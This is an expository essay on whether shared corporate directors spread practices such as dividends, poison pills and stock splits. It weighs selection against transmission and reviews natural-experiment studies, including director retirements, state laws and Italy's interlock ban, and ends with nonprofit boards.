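Suppose half of firms are eager to adopt a practice and half are reluctant. Eager firms have a 60 percent chance of adopting it and reluctant firms a 20 percent chance, regardless of what other firms do. Each firm has one interlock, and 80 percent of interlocks join two firms of the same type. A researcher can see the interlocks and the adoptions, but not the types.

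Out of every 100 firms, 30 eager ones and 10 reluctant ones adopt, so 75 percent of the 40 adopters are eager. Of the 60 firms that do not adopt, 20 are eager, or 33 percent.

If a firm's partner has adopted, there is a 60 percent chance that both are eager (0.75 × 0.8) and a 5 percent chance that the firm is eager but its partner is reluctant (0.25 × 0.2). The firm is therefore eager with a probability of 65 percent, and it adopts with a probability of 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 20 = 46 percent. If the partner has not adopted, the firm is eager with a probability of (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.2) = 40 percent, and it adopts with a probability of 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 20 = 36 percent.

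A tie to an adopter thus seems to raise the adoption rate by ten percentage points, although no firm has influenced another. A larger sample would make the false effect look more certain. Knowing that the partner adopted first doesn't help either, because an earlier adoption is just as strong a sign of the partner's type.

Firm fixed effects would not remove the gap either. If no firm had the practice at the start, comparing each firm with its own past is the same as counting which firms adopted it, and the gap is still ten points. Fixed effects fail because a firm's eagerness, though constant, had no effect until the practice existed.

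Recording each firm's type would solve the problem, because eager firms adopt 60 percent of the time whoever their partners are. A rough measure would help much less. One that classifies four in five firms correctly would still leave a gap of about six percentage points among firms classified as eager and seven among those classified as reluctant.

How strong would selection have to be to produce the 40 percent difference in adoption rates found for poison pills? While adopters are still few, a tie to one raises a firm's apparent adoption rate by

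(2*s* − 1) × [(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)]²

where *s* is the share of ties that join firms of the same type, and eager firms adopt *k* times as fast as reluctant ones. With *s* at 80 percent, eager firms would have to adopt ten times as fast. That is a lot to ask of a trait nobody recorded, so selection of this kind probably does not explain the whole difference. It could easily explain part of it, since a threefold gap between the types gives 15 percent. A small, close-knit minority can produce larger effects. If eager firms are a tenth of the total and 40 percent of their ties are to each other, a tenfold gap gives 67 percent.

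### Selection on traits nobody recorded

The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this difficulty is general. Network researchers call selection "homophily" and transmission "contagion." The proof assumes that an unrecorded trait affects both who has ties to whom and how they behave, and that one party's past behavior can influence another only if the two have a tie. Under these assumptions, researchers cannot determine how much contagion there is from data on ties and behavior, however large the sample.

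A partner's past behavior is evidence about the partner's trait. Because the two firms share a director, the partner's trait is also evidence about the focal firm's trait, which affects what the focal firm does next. The partner's past therefore predicts the focal firm's future even without contagion. Shalizi and Thomas show that this association remains after controlling for the focal firm's own past, and that it also remains if ties and traits change over time or if all the relationships are linear.

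The shared trait can be as simple as a recent injury. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the hypothetical example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose weight then changes because of the injuries. A researcher who knew only about the friendship and the weight changes would wrongly conclude that one student's weight had influenced the other's.

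Behavior can appear to spread in a particular direction even when no one influences anyone else. Some researchers have hoped to detect influence by testing whether people follow the friends they name more than those friends follow them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced each other, and in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs the estimates still showed this pattern, because the people whom others named differed systematically from those who named them. Interlocks created by executives have a similar imbalance, since companies whose executives are invited onto other boards are probably larger and more prominent than the companies that invite them. A practice that seems to move from the executives' companies to the inviting companies is therefore weaker evidence of transmission than it looks.

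Copying can also look like independent choice. In another simulation, people copied their neighbors at random, and a trait affected who their neighbors were but not what they chose. After a few hundred rounds, the trait nevertheless predicted their choices. Similarly, if a practice spreads through shared directors within an industry, the firms will seem to have adopted it for their own reasons, and a researcher who controls for industry will remove part of that effect from the estimate. Heavy controls can therefore make an estimate too small, although selection more often makes it too large.

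To avoid the problem, a researcher has to observe either everything in the trait that affects behavior or everything in it that affects ties, which is difficult. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics and still could not rule out the influence of an unmeasured one. For interlocks, it may be more promising to learn how boards choose directors, since nominating committees at least know why they approached someone, although public databases don't record those reasons.

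Researchers can also make a comparison with a partner who shares the trait but cannot have exerted the influence. One study of widowhood compared men's wives with their ex-wives, on the assumption that men had chosen both in much the same way. The equivalent for boards is a firm that shared a director with the focal firm at some other time. Chiu and colleagues made roughly this comparison for accounting manipulation, and Chen and colleagues did so for dismissals by following companies after a director had left.

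### The reflection problem

Even if researchers can observe every relevant trait, another obstacle remains. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Manski (1991) distinguished an endogenous effect, in which people respond to what their group does, from an exogenous effect, in which they respond to what their group is like. A teenager might drop out of school because classmates drop out, or because of the classmates' family backgrounds. Only the endogenous effect is what interlock researchers mean by transmission.

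Suppose a firm's dividend *y* depends on the average dividend *ȳ* in its group of interlocked firms and on its own cash *z*:

*y* = *βȳ* + *γz*

Averaging this equation over the group gives *ȳ* = *βȳ* + *γz̄*, where *z̄* is the group's average cash. So *ȳ* = *γz̄*/(1 − *β*), and substituting this into the first equation gives

*y* = [*βγ*/(1 − *β*)]*z̄* + *γz*

The group's dividends have dropped out of the equation, but its cash remains. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.4, the equation becomes *y* = 0.4*z̄* + 0.4*z*. But the same equation would hold if firms ignored each other's dividends and directors from cash-rich companies favored generous payouts on every board they joined. Manski called this the reflection problem, because the group's behavior only reflects the behavior of its members.

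The two explanations predict different effects from a change such as a tax cut. Suppose a firm and its group both average $100 million in cash, so both explanations predict a dividend of $80 million. A tax cut then raises *γ* from 0.4 to 0.6. If firms copy each other's dividends, each firm also responds to the others' increases, and the dividend rises to $120 million. If they respond only to cash, it rises to $100 million.

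Manski assumes that the researcher knows each person's group and that no unrecorded factor affects the whole group. Even under these favorable assumptions, the researcher cannot recover *β* in a linear model if the characteristics that define the groups fully determine those that affect behavior, or if the two are unrelated. In the unrelated case, every group has the same average, so there is nothing to compare. The published version, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), concludes that the prospects are better when the two are moderately related. A researcher who does not know the groups in advance cannot work them out from behavior. Lists of directors give interlock researchers an obvious candidate for the group, but the firms that Westphal and colleagues studied seem to have watched their competitors, which a study of interlocked pairs would leave out.

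Most interlock researchers avoid the simultaneous form of the problem by relating a firm's behavior to what its partners did earlier. Manski accepted that lags can help, but only if the researcher knows the true delay, and he found that researchers seldom had evidence for the delay they chose. Interlock researchers seldom have that evidence either. Lerner and Osgood used partners' behavior from the previous year, while Chiu and colleagues combined the current year with the previous two.

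Cohen-Cole (2004) showed that the reflection problem can also disappear when people respond to more than one overlapping group. In an interlock network, A may share a director with B, and B with C, while A and C have no tie. If C's cash predicts A's dividend, the most likely route is through B's dividend. This reasoning fails, however, if an unrecorded trait brought A, B and C close together in the network. Shalizi and Thomas asked whether data on individual ties could identify influence where Manski's group averages could not, and proved that selection remains a problem.

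Manski thought that much of the evidence would have to come from experiments and from people's own accounts of their decisions. The survey by Westphal and colleagues is one of the few attempts to collect such accounts from companies.

### Why boards share directors

Selection is less of a concern if boards choose directors for reasons unrelated to the practice under study. *Board Interlocking in Chilean Corporations* (Enrione and Zerboni, 2018) reviews the possible reasons for an appointment. A company may want access to a bank or the prestige of a well-known name, while the director may want the fee, the status or contacts for a future job. The paper cites a study of large Dutch firms in which most appointments went to a small number of experienced people, apparently for their own qualities rather than for the companies they represented.

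Zajac (1988), in *Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy*, questioned the common assumption that companies create interlocks deliberately to coordinate with each other. He constructed a baseline for judging the number of ties between competitors. Without one, a researcher may read a purpose into ties that would have arisen anyway because some directors sit on several boards.

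But interlocks can follow a pattern across firms even when the tie between a particular pair is accidental. In Chile, Enrione and Zerboni found that interlocking was associated with a firm's ownership structure, industry and regulation, all of which could also affect its dividends or takeover defenses. Notes from the University of Oregon describe interlocks as one kind of tie among several, including clubs, schooling, kinship and policy associations. As with political giving, any of these could make two firms similar before they share a director.

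Palmer (1983), in *Interpreting Corporate Interlocks from Broken Ties*, studied interlocks that ended accidentally, when a director died or retired. According to the University of Oregon notes, most were not restored right away, which is some evidence against the idea that interlocks exist to coordinate particular pairs of firms.

It is weak evidence against selection. In the example above, a board that lost its director would choose another from a firm of the same type 80 percent of the time. With 250 eager firms to choose from, it would rarely pick the same firm again. The old tie would look expendable even though the board was still choosing directors by firm type.

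### The "so what?" question

Mizruchi reviewed more basic criticisms of interlock research in 1996. According to Enrione and Zerboni, some critics objected that researchers knew very little about how an interlock might change a company's behavior and were missing most of what happens on boards. Others accepted the statistical approach but argued that interlocks "just do not predict much that is interesting". They said directors join boards for many reasons, which may have little to do with any relationship between the companies.

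Mizruchi conceded that some of this criticism was fair. He told Chirikov (2015) that early network researchers could draw beautiful pictures but had no answer when people asked "so what?" He thought they had an answer by the 1990s. In *Social Network Analysis*, he listed studies that linked boards to poison pills, acquisitions, political activity, borrowing and hiring chief executives from outside the company.

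The list answers the charge that interlocks predict nothing, but it is less convincing as evidence that they transmit behavior. Several of the studies counted the outside directors on a board without checking whether those directors' other companies had acted first. A board with many outsiders may resist a raider or approve a golden parachute because it is more independent, without having learned anything from another firm. The objection about process received a weaker reply. Mizruchi plausibly suggested that executives of interlocked firms exchange information about political candidates, but he inferred these conversations from the donations.

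*Networks of corporate power revisited* (Cronin, 2011) found only 142 articles on interlocks published between 1969 and 2009, with a slump after a large ten-country comparison appeared in 1985. Research revived with the arrival of commercial databases, which made long panels possible. Cronin considered such panels necessary for confident conclusions about causes, although the example shows that selection can still bias their results.

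Smith and Sarabi (2020), in *“What do interlocks do” revisited*, analyzed 718 publications that cited Mizruchi's review. Corporate elites, the capitalist economy and corporate governance remained the main subjects, while gender diversity and globalization were growing. Researchers had evidently studied many topics related to interlocks instead of concentrating on whether the original associations were causal.

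### Results that nobody publishes

The published literature may also overstate the links between interlocks and corporate practices, because researchers who find no link may not write up the result, and journals may reject it if they do. Databases make this worse because anyone with a list of directors can easily test dozens of practices, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

Selective publication also exaggerates effects that are real. In the replication of Haunschild's acquisition study, the standard error was 0.023, so an estimate had to exceed about 0.045 to be significant. Suppose the true effect were 0.025 and many teams ran studies of the same precision. Only about one team in five would get a significant positive result, and those teams' estimates would average 0.058, more than twice the true effect.

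Some null results are published. Reuning-Elliot reported one for German acquisitions, and Cronin describes mixed findings on whether interlocks improve company performance, including some studies that found no general association and some that found a negative one. Null results for transmission more often appear beside a positive result that makes them interesting, such as the finding that golden parachutes did not spread along the same board ties as poison pills. Nobody knows how many others went unpublished. Shi's study is less exposed to publication bias than most because it reports on eight corporate actions together, including those with weak evidence of transmission.

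### Which designs suffer most

The pair studies of political giving are the most vulnerable to the reflection problem and to selection, because they cover a single election.

Adoption histories show the order of events, but they can't rule out that firms with similar unrecorded traits tend both to share directors and to adopt the same practices. The best evidence against that explanation is a contrast it would not predict, such as the case of golden parachutes or the weaker influence of interlocks on members of the Business Roundtable. The secrecy of option backdating is less useful, because executives with loose standards may have preferred the same directors.

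Panels with firm fixed effects are weakest for new practices, as in the example. A large effect is weak evidence against selection if the practice is also rare. The tripling of climate lobbying that Lerner and Osgood reported is far more than selection could produce in the example, but a small group of firms that share directors and a strong interest in climate policy could produce it. Because Lerner and Osgood adjusted for each industry and year, such a group would have to include firms from several industries or make up only part of one.

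Chen and colleagues' study of chief executive dismissals is among the least exposed to the problem of firms choosing similar partners. Its outcome is not a resemblance between two firms, so such choices do not automatically create the effect.

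## Natural experiments that create or break ties

A natural experiment is an event outside the firms' control that changes ties or behavior at some firms but not others. It can help separate transmission from selection. When such an event ends the tie between two firms, they should behave less alike if the director was carrying ideas between their boards, but just as alike as before if they chose the same director only because they were already similar.

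Suitable events are hard to find. When Shi reviewed the field in 2025, most studies of interlocks were still correlational.

### Ties that end when a director turns 72

Many American boards make directors retire at a fixed age, most often 70, 72 or 75. In 2023, 69 percent of S&P 500 companies had such a rule. When a shared director reaches the limit at one company and has to leave its board, the tie to the other company ends, regardless of either company's dividend plans. Shi used these departures to study eight corporate actions, from dividend changes to stock splits.

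Companies do not always enforce the rule. In 2021 Boeing raised its retirement age from 65 to 70 to keep its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, who had just turned 64. If boards make exceptions for the directors they value most, then which ties survive again depends on the boards' choices. Shi therefore ignored each company's own limit and recorded only whether the shared director had turned 72, the most common age for leaving a board.

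Turning 72 serves here as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes whether a tie exists but affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers can check that it changes ties. A pair of firms was 9.46 percentage points less likely to have a tie once the shared director had turned 72, and this estimate was very precise. But they have to assume that turning 72 doesn't affect the outcome in some other way, and the whole result depends on that assumption.

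Shi followed 39,951 pairs of firms that had shared exactly one director, from when the tie formed until after it ended. A pair mirrors an action in a given quarter if one firm takes it that quarter and the other took it within the previous 16.

Suppose the shared director turns 72 in 100,000 pairs of firms. About 9,460 pairs lose their tie as a result. The published estimates imply that the whole group then mirrors about 26 fewer dividend initiations per quarter. If age matters only because it ends ties, all 26 must come from the 9,460 pairs that lost their tie. A tie therefore raises the chance of mirroring by 26/9,460, or about 0.27 percentage points per quarter. The actual regression also includes fixed effects for each pair and for the two firms' industries in each quarter.

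The table gives the four statistically significant results. The effects are in percentage points per pair per quarter.

| Action | Average rate | Effect of a tie | Effect as a share of the average rate | Effect after adjusting for the director's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | 0.05% | 0.27 | 540% | 0.14 |
| Raising a dividend by at least 20% | 0.6% | 1.01 | 168% | 0.30 (not significant) |
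| Selling new shares | 0.7% | 0.64 | 91% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Splitting shares | 0.2% | 1.07 | 535% | 0.38 |

The relative effects are so large partly because the actions are rare. Only about one pair in 2,000 mirrors a dividend initiation in a given quarter. The main estimates for dividend initiations and splits are significant at the 1 percent level, but those for large dividend increases and share offerings are significant only at the 10 percent level, which is a weak standard when eight actions are tested at once.

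For the other four actions (ending a dividend, cutting one sharply, buying back shares and merging shares into fewer), the estimates were positive but not significant. This makes sense for merging shares, because companies often do it to keep the price above a stock exchange's minimum, which leaves little for a director from another board to influence. The estimate for buybacks is so imprecise that a tie could still double the rate.

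### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

The two largest relative effects, on dividend initiations and splits, cannot hold for the average tie. The pairs had a tie in about half of all quarters. If a tie added 0.27 percentage points on average, firms would mirror dividend initiations in at least 0.135 percent of quarters, even if they never did so without a tie. The actual rate is 0.05 percent. For splits, the minimum would be 0.54 percent, but the actual rate is 0.2 percent.

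One possible reason is that the estimates cover only ties that end because a director turns 72. These directors may have served for many years, and Shi found that long-serving directors had more influence on several of the actions. Their ties may actually transmit more behavior than most.

But firms may also mirror each other less as the director ages because the firms are aging too, which is unrelated to the tie. A company that already pays a dividend cannot initiate one, and it has less reason to split its shares once its fastest growth is over. An indicator for turning 72 would pick up some of this gradual decline. When Shi added the director's age to the model, the effect on dividend initiations fell by about half and the effect on splits by almost two-thirds. These smaller estimates are the better guide, and they are still 2.8 and 1.9 times the average rates.

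Turning 72 ends fewer than one tie in ten, so this method multiplies any other effect of reaching that age by more than ten. If losing an experienced director made boards slightly more cautious, and that caution alone reduced mirroring by 0.01 percentage points, the reduction would appear in the results as a tie effect of 0.11 points.

Shi checked for such errors with a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the true effect should be zero. The test used pairs whose tie had already ended, so the director's turning 72 could not break it. Shi found no effect on mirroring that was significant at the 5 percent level, which supports the assumption behind the instrument.

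The support is weaker than it first appears, though. In the main analysis, the rate of mirrored dividend increases fell by about 0.10 percentage points after the director turned 72. In the placebo test, it fell by 0.11 points (standard error 0.07), so the test cannot rule out that age explains the entire result for dividend increases. For splits, the placebo fall was about 40 percent as large as the fall in the main analysis.

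Comparing the common retirement ages provides another check on the assumption that turning 70, 72 or 75 matters only because it ends ties. If the assumption is true, each age should lead to about the same estimate. For share offerings, the estimates differed in every combination of ages in the main model. Shi suggests that a board might hurry to sell shares before an influential director leaves, in which case the retirement would affect offerings other than by ending the tie. For splits, the estimates for 70 and 72 were similar, but the estimate for 75 differed. These differences do not prove that the assumption is false, because retirements at different ages may end different kinds of tie.

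Tied firms might also take more actions of every kind, in which case one would sometimes follow the other by chance. Shi found little sign of this, except that tied firms made more large dividend changes in both directions. That is another reason to discount the result for dividend increases. Other connections between the firms seem less of a problem, since the estimates barely changed when the model included customer-supplier relationships, activist hedge funds that had targeted both firms, or large shared shareholders.

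The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty in the estimates, because all the pairs linked by the same director reach the age threshold on the same birthday.

This is fairly good evidence that shared directors transmit dividend initiations and stock splits, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for large dividend increases and share offerings is weak. Even the better results apply mainly to established companies with older directors. In 2023, 63 percent of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that includes many smaller firms, had no retirement age for directors. Shi also left out financial firms and utilities.

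### A comparison of matched firms

Shi also made a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on retirement ages. Each time a firm took one of the eight actions, Shi matched a firm interlocked with it to another firm of similar market value in the same industry. Neither of the matched firms had taken the action in the previous two years, and Shi then followed both for four years.

This gave smaller figures. Across all eight actions, tied firms were 0.22 percentage points more likely than their matches to take the same action in a given quarter. The difference was 0.13 points for dividend initiations, 0.43 for large dividend increases and 0.27 for splits. The 0.14-point difference for share offerings was not statistically significant.

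These figures count actions per firm, while the retirement estimates count them per pair, so relative effects are easier to compare. Shi puts the three significant effects at 36 to 44 percent of the average rate, but that average includes the two years before the event, when by design neither firm acted. Compared with the matched firms' rate after the event, the increase was closer to 25 to 35 percent, similar to the 40 percent difference that Davis's model implies for poison pills. For dividends, the increase amounts to about two additional initiations per 100 tied firms over four years.

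For most of the actions, tied firms tended to respond either within two quarters of the first firm's action or about a year after it. Shi attributes the later responses to boards' annual policy reviews. This pattern provides some of the evidence on delays that Manski found lacking, although firms responding to the same business conditions might also act within a year of each other.

The matched comparison covers a wider range of ties than the retirement design, but it controls for selection much less well because it matches firms only on size, broad industry and recent actions. It also leaves out short ties, since it includes only shared directors who stayed at least four years after the first firm acted.

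### Laws that changed one of the two firms

A natural experiment can also leave the tie in place and change conditions at one of the two linked firms. In *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices*, Pouyan Foroughi and three colleagues used state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors.

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or executives on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require the shareholder to ask the board to act before suing. The board almost always refuses, because its members are usually among those the shareholder wants to sue. Earlier research by Ian Appel found that companies incorporated in these states then adopted more provisions that protect managers from shareholders and takeovers.

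*Essays on Corporate Finance and Governance* (Nguyen 2017), a dissertation containing an early draft of the study, explains the method with two imaginary companies. One is incorporated in Georgia, which passed its law in 1989, and the other in Virginia, which passed its law in 1992. Ms. X joined both boards before 1989. The Georgia company adopts a poison pill in 1990, and the Virginia company adopts one in 1991. Georgia's law did not apply to the Virginia company, and neither company could have chosen Ms. X in response to it. Mr. Y joined both boards after 1989, so the Georgia company may have picked him because of the law. The study therefore measured influence only through directors like Ms. X.

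Foroughi and colleagues used the entrenchment index, which gives a company one point for each of six provisions it has, including a poison pill, a golden parachute and a classified board, where only some directors come up for election each year. They estimated that when the laws raised the average index of a company's interlock partners by one point, the company's own index rose by 0.333 points. Most of the increase came from poison pills and classified boards. Golden parachutes contributed little, which is consistent with Davis and Greve's finding that they did not spread from board to board in the 1980s.

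Nguyen measures the effect differently, using 11,814 company-years from 1990 to 2006. A company's index was 0.22 points higher when half its directors had recently experienced such a law on another board than when none had. That is a substantial difference, given an average index of 2, but few companies have so many of these directors. One such director on a board of ten would add only about 0.04 points.

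The pattern across companies looks like learning. The effect was stronger when the shared directors sat on the governance committee, and weaker when the company's directors already had experience with takeover attempts and so needed less advice. Busier boards also followed their partners more, whereas Shi found that busy shared directors transmitted less. Both may be true if an overstretched board relies heavily on whichever member has studied the question.

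Foroughi and colleagues point out that career concerns could also explain their results. If the laws made managers more powerful, directors might support managers on all their boards, hoping to be invited onto others. Ms. X could then support managers at the Virginia company because of the law, even if the Georgia company had adopted nothing. The shared director would still carry the law's effect between companies, but the figure of 0.333 would no longer measure how a company responds to its partners' behavior.

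### Whether the laws changed anything

A more basic objection is that the laws may not have affected the companies they covered. Ahn, Patatoukas and Solomon (2023), in *Universal Demand Laws Did Not Increase Management Entrenchment*, examined the database this research depends on, which records companies' provisions only every two or three years. As a result, a poison pill that a company adopted shortly before a law can look like a response to it.

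Ahn and colleagues identified 110 affected companies with records from both before and after a law. Twenty appeared to have raised their index by adopting a total of 23 provisions. But when they looked up the dates, they found that the companies had announced 16 of the 23 before the law. Only seven companies had raised their index afterward. With the dates corrected, the effect of the laws in Appel's model was indistinguishable from zero.

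As a group, the 20 companies' shares had also trailed the market by as much as 38 percent in the two years before they adopted the provisions. Boards of companies whose shares have performed that poorly have good reason to fear a takeover, whatever the rules on shareholder lawsuits.

This criticism is a serious problem for the interlock study, even though it concerns the companies under the new laws rather than the firms tied to them, and a sample of 110 could miss a modest effect. Nguyen used the same source of governance data and filled the gaps between surveys with the previous survey's values, which makes some provisions appear in the data later than firms adopted them. And if the laws barely changed what the partners did, they cannot be used to measure how other firms responded. The 0.333 would then come from dividing one small, uncertain number by another. It would be unwise to rely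 on it until someone repeats the analysis with correct dates.

Even at face value, the estimate probably applies mostly to Delaware companies that shared a director with a company from one of the 23 states. Those states accounted for only about 15 percent of public companies, while nearly 55 percent were incorporated in Delaware, which never passed such a law.

### Clashing meeting dates

Most of these designs rely on ties that end, but researchers can also use accidents that prevent ties from forming. A person on two boards normally has to attend both companies' annual shareholder meetings, so companies whose meetings fall on the same date are less likely to share a director.

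*Social learning in information technology investment* (Cheng, Rai and colleagues, 2021) used this instrument, according to Shi, to study companies' spending on information technology from 2001 to 2008. It found that a firm spent more when its interlocked firms spent more. The relationship was stronger when the interlocked firms were good at managing technology, but only if the firm itself had an active board, meaning one that spent enough time together for directors to talk. The spending that the paper attributed to interlocks was also associated with better performance, again only at firms with active boards.

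The role of board time is useful evidence because, if the firms were merely similar, it is not obvious why their resemblance would depend on how much time one board spends in discussion. The subject is also unusual, since managers probably have more say than directors over computer systems. If the result is right, interlocks can affect operating decisions as well as matters the board controls, such as dividends.

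This method assumes that meeting dates are unrelated to spending, which could be wrong. Companies usually hold annual meetings a few months after their financial year ends, and companies in the same industry often use the same financial year, so firms with clashing dates may be more alike than other firms. That would tend to hide transmission, because the pairs less likely to share a director would resemble each other for other reasons. The estimate describes firms that would share a director if their meeting dates didn't clash, and leaves out directors who would serve on both boards regardless.

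### Deaths and retirements in India

*Corporate Networks and Peer Effects in Firm Policies* (Patnam, 2011) studied publicly listed Indian companies from 1998 to 2010. Unlike the United States, India did not ban interlocks between competitors. One person could sit on as many as 15 boards.

Patnam used changes in a firm's board ties caused by directors' deaths and retirements as an instrument for the behavior of the firm's partners, the companies with which it shares directors. For example, a firm might have three partners that invest 10, 20 and 60 million rupees in shares and other securities, an average of 30 million. If the director it shares with the third company dies, the average for its remaining partners falls to 15 million, although no company has changed its policy. If the firm then invests less, the third company's example may have been part of the reason for its earlier investments.

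An increase of one standard deviation in partners' investment in securities raised the growth of a firm's own investment by 0.16 standard deviations. For executive pay, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations. Companies with stronger ties were also more likely to invest in the same individual stocks, which is more specific than a general tendency to invest. A director could plausibly have recommended those stocks, but companies with the same business interests might buy them without any advice.

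Ties between industries had a positive effect on investment and pay, while ties within an industry had almost none. Patnam had expected firms to ignore information from competitors. The result differs from Cabezon and Hoberg's finding that technology spread most where director networks connected rivals, but a competitor's technology is probably more useful to a firm than the competitor's stock portfolio.

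Deaths are more plausibly accidental than retirements, because a director may retire when a company changes direction. The design would also fail if firms replaced lost directors with people from similarly connected companies. Patnam found that firms that lost a director this way were no more likely than others to form a new tie in the next period, which makes this less of a concern. The analysis also controlled for the direct effect of losing a director and for changes common to a business group within an industry. The second control matters because many listed companies in India belong to family or ownership groups. The estimate describes Indian firms whose shared directors died or retired, and informal relationships between companies may have mattered more there than in the United States.

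### Classmates instead of directors

Harvard Business School randomly assigns MBA students to sections within each class. Patnam reports that Shue, in *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (2013), found executive pay and acquisition strategy to be more similar among graduates from the same section than among those from different sections of the same class. The study does not examine board ties.

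Random assignment deals with selection better than any of the interlock designs, because the students did not choose their section. The similarity could still come from something that affected the whole section, such as a persuasive teacher, rather than from contact between graduates. The result also covers only Harvard graduates who went on to senior positions.

This evidence makes it more believable that executives influence each other's decisions, but it also supports the suspicion that some companies are alike because of old school ties rather than shared directors.

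### Value, profits and innovation

Some of the clearest breaks in director networks provide more evidence about the value of ties than about whether companies copy each other. A tie can benefit a company without changing its policies, and companies can copy policies that don't benefit them.

In December 2011, during a government debt crisis, Italy announced a ban on shared directors between large financial and insurance companies. Banks had long held a central place in Italian boardrooms, so the ban changed the whole corporate network, including ties between companies outside finance. Faia, Mayer and Pezone (2021), in *The Value of Firm Networks*, predicted how the ban would affect each listed company's centrality, a measure that is higher for companies with many ties or with ties to well-connected companies. They compared the predictions with share prices.

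A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted centrality was associated with a return 0.9 percentage points higher over the three days around the announcement. The effect was strongest at companies that few analysts followed or that were hard to value. Faia and colleagues concluded that connections help reassure outsiders about a company. They had expected young and growing companies to benefit most if connections mainly helped firms learn, but found no sign that these companies did. So the value investors placed on ties is not evidence that ties spread practices.

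The main threat to this design is that the ban was part of a large package that also raised taxes and changed pensions. Investors might have been reacting to those measures, or to news about government debt, in ways that affected well-connected companies more. The results held when Faia and colleagues adjusted for companies' exposure to the government's borrowing costs and excluded industries that other parts of the package might have affected. The estimate describes listed companies in Italy, where banks had much more influence over the network than in the United States by 2011. Higher share prices may also reflect weaker competition, which would harm customers.

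*Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*, by Roma Poberejsky, uses mergers to study ties between rivals. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was on Apple's board in 2007 when Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, emailed him to ask that Google's recruiters stop approaching Apple's staff. Schmidt and another shared director each gave up one of their two seats in 2009, during a federal investigation. Six of the eight recent Justice Department cases over interlocks between rivals involved companies in research-intensive industries, according to *On the purpose of new board overlap enabled by corporate opportunity waivers* (2026).

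When a merger broke a tie between competitors, the firms' cumulative return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) fell by 3 percentage points and did not recover for at least five years. The firms also began to develop more similar technologies. In the narrow areas where they competed, they produced 17 percent fewer patents, and the value of each patent fell by 30 percent. Poberejsky found no such decline in patents when firms that did not compete lost a tie.

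These ties seem to have made rivals less alike, perhaps because a director who knew both research programs could steer each firm away from the other's projects. The results also fit Gopalan and colleagues' evidence that new ties between competitors raise profit margins through coordination.

The estimates depend on the assumption that the merger harmed the firm only by ending the tie. This is plausible when the merging companies do little business in the firm's market. But if one of them is a competitor, the merger may also create a stronger rival, which could itself reduce the firm's profits and patents. The estimates apply only to public US companies that shared a director with a competitor.

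## Evidence from nonprofit boards

All of these natural experiments concern companies, and many of the decisions traced from board to board, such as dividends and stock splits, have no equivalent at a charity. *Who sits at the boardroom table?* (2017), by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, reports that nonprofit directors help to find money and technical support as well as overseeing the organization. Large companies seldom ask their directors for such help. Because of this fundraising, two nonprofits that share a director may end up with the same donors even if neither has copied the other.

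### How nonprofit boards differ

*Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) points out that nonprofits have no shareholders with a claim on their profits, and that their managers face no threat of a takeover. (The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it is a nonprofit that controls a company with outside investors.) The lack of shareholders and takeovers could make transmission more or less likely. A nonprofit can keep a harmful practice for years because no raider will buy it and reverse the decision, but a board under little pressure also has less reason to look for new practices.

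Nonprofit results are also harder to measure. Directors can judge a company by its share price, as in the study of chief executive dismissals, but a homeless shelter and an orchestra have no common measure. If boards rely more on shared directors when they are uncertain, as Haunschild expected for acquisition premiums, those directors should influence nonprofits more than companies. But the information they bring may be less useful, because a director can report that another shelter hired more caseworkers but probably not whether more people found permanent housing as a result.

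Most nonprofit directors are volunteers, and many are donors. Wang and Elfenbein list public service, status, professional contacts and benefits to the director's employer among the motives for serving. A board will listen to a director whose gifts pay two staff salaries, whatever that director has seen on other boards, so representation is a more plausible channel here than on most corporate boards. Representation is also hard to observe. *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022) criticizes the fact that American nonprofits do not have to disclose what their directors give. If donations rise after a well-connected director joins, researchers usually can't tell whether the director gave the money or persuaded someone else to.

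Nonprofit boards are often larger than corporate ones. If every director holds one other board seat, a board of 30 has 30 ties to other boards, compared with ten for a board of ten, but a single director is easier to outvote on the larger board. A typical nonprofit may therefore have more ties than a company, each with less influence.

### Corporate giving in Minneapolis–St. Paul

The best-known early evidence comes from Minneapolis and St. Paul, where companies had a national reputation for generosity. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman (1989), in *Mimetic Processes Within an Interorganizational Field*, studied gifts from 75 companies to 198 nonprofits in 1980 and 1984. They expected companies to imitate each other because donors get so little feedback. A company may never learn that a youth program it funded was poor, though it would soon notice if equipment it bought was faulty.

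They measured three kinds of tie, and only the ties between nonprofits were strictly board interlocks. Two companies had a tie between giving officers, the employees who handled donations, if the officers at each company said they knew a giving officer at the other. They had a tie between chief executives if both executives belonged to the same boards or clubs, with a shared country club counting as much as a shared corporate board.

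Galaskiewicz and Wasserman then predicted how much each company gave each nonprofit in 1984, accounting for its 1980 gift and, in most of the models, its profits. For example, if company A's chief executive belonged to the same club as the heads of B and C, they used B's and C's 1980 gifts to the orchestra to predict A's 1984 gift. For ties between nonprofits, they looked at whether the company had already funded other nonprofits that shared directors with the one in question. All three kinds of tie predicted larger gifts, and so did indirect ties through one intermediary.

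Popularity could produce much of this pattern without any imitation. Suppose 40 of the 75 companies supported the orchestra in 1980 and four supported a small shelter. A chief executive who knew 15 of the other chief executives would know, on average, eight whose companies supported the orchestra and fewer than one whose company supported the shelter. In 1984, a company looking for a new cause would be more likely to pick the orchestra than the shelter, even if it ignored what its chief executive's acquaintances did. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman partly accounted for a nonprofit's reputation among local philanthropic leaders, but not for its size or the prestige of its board.

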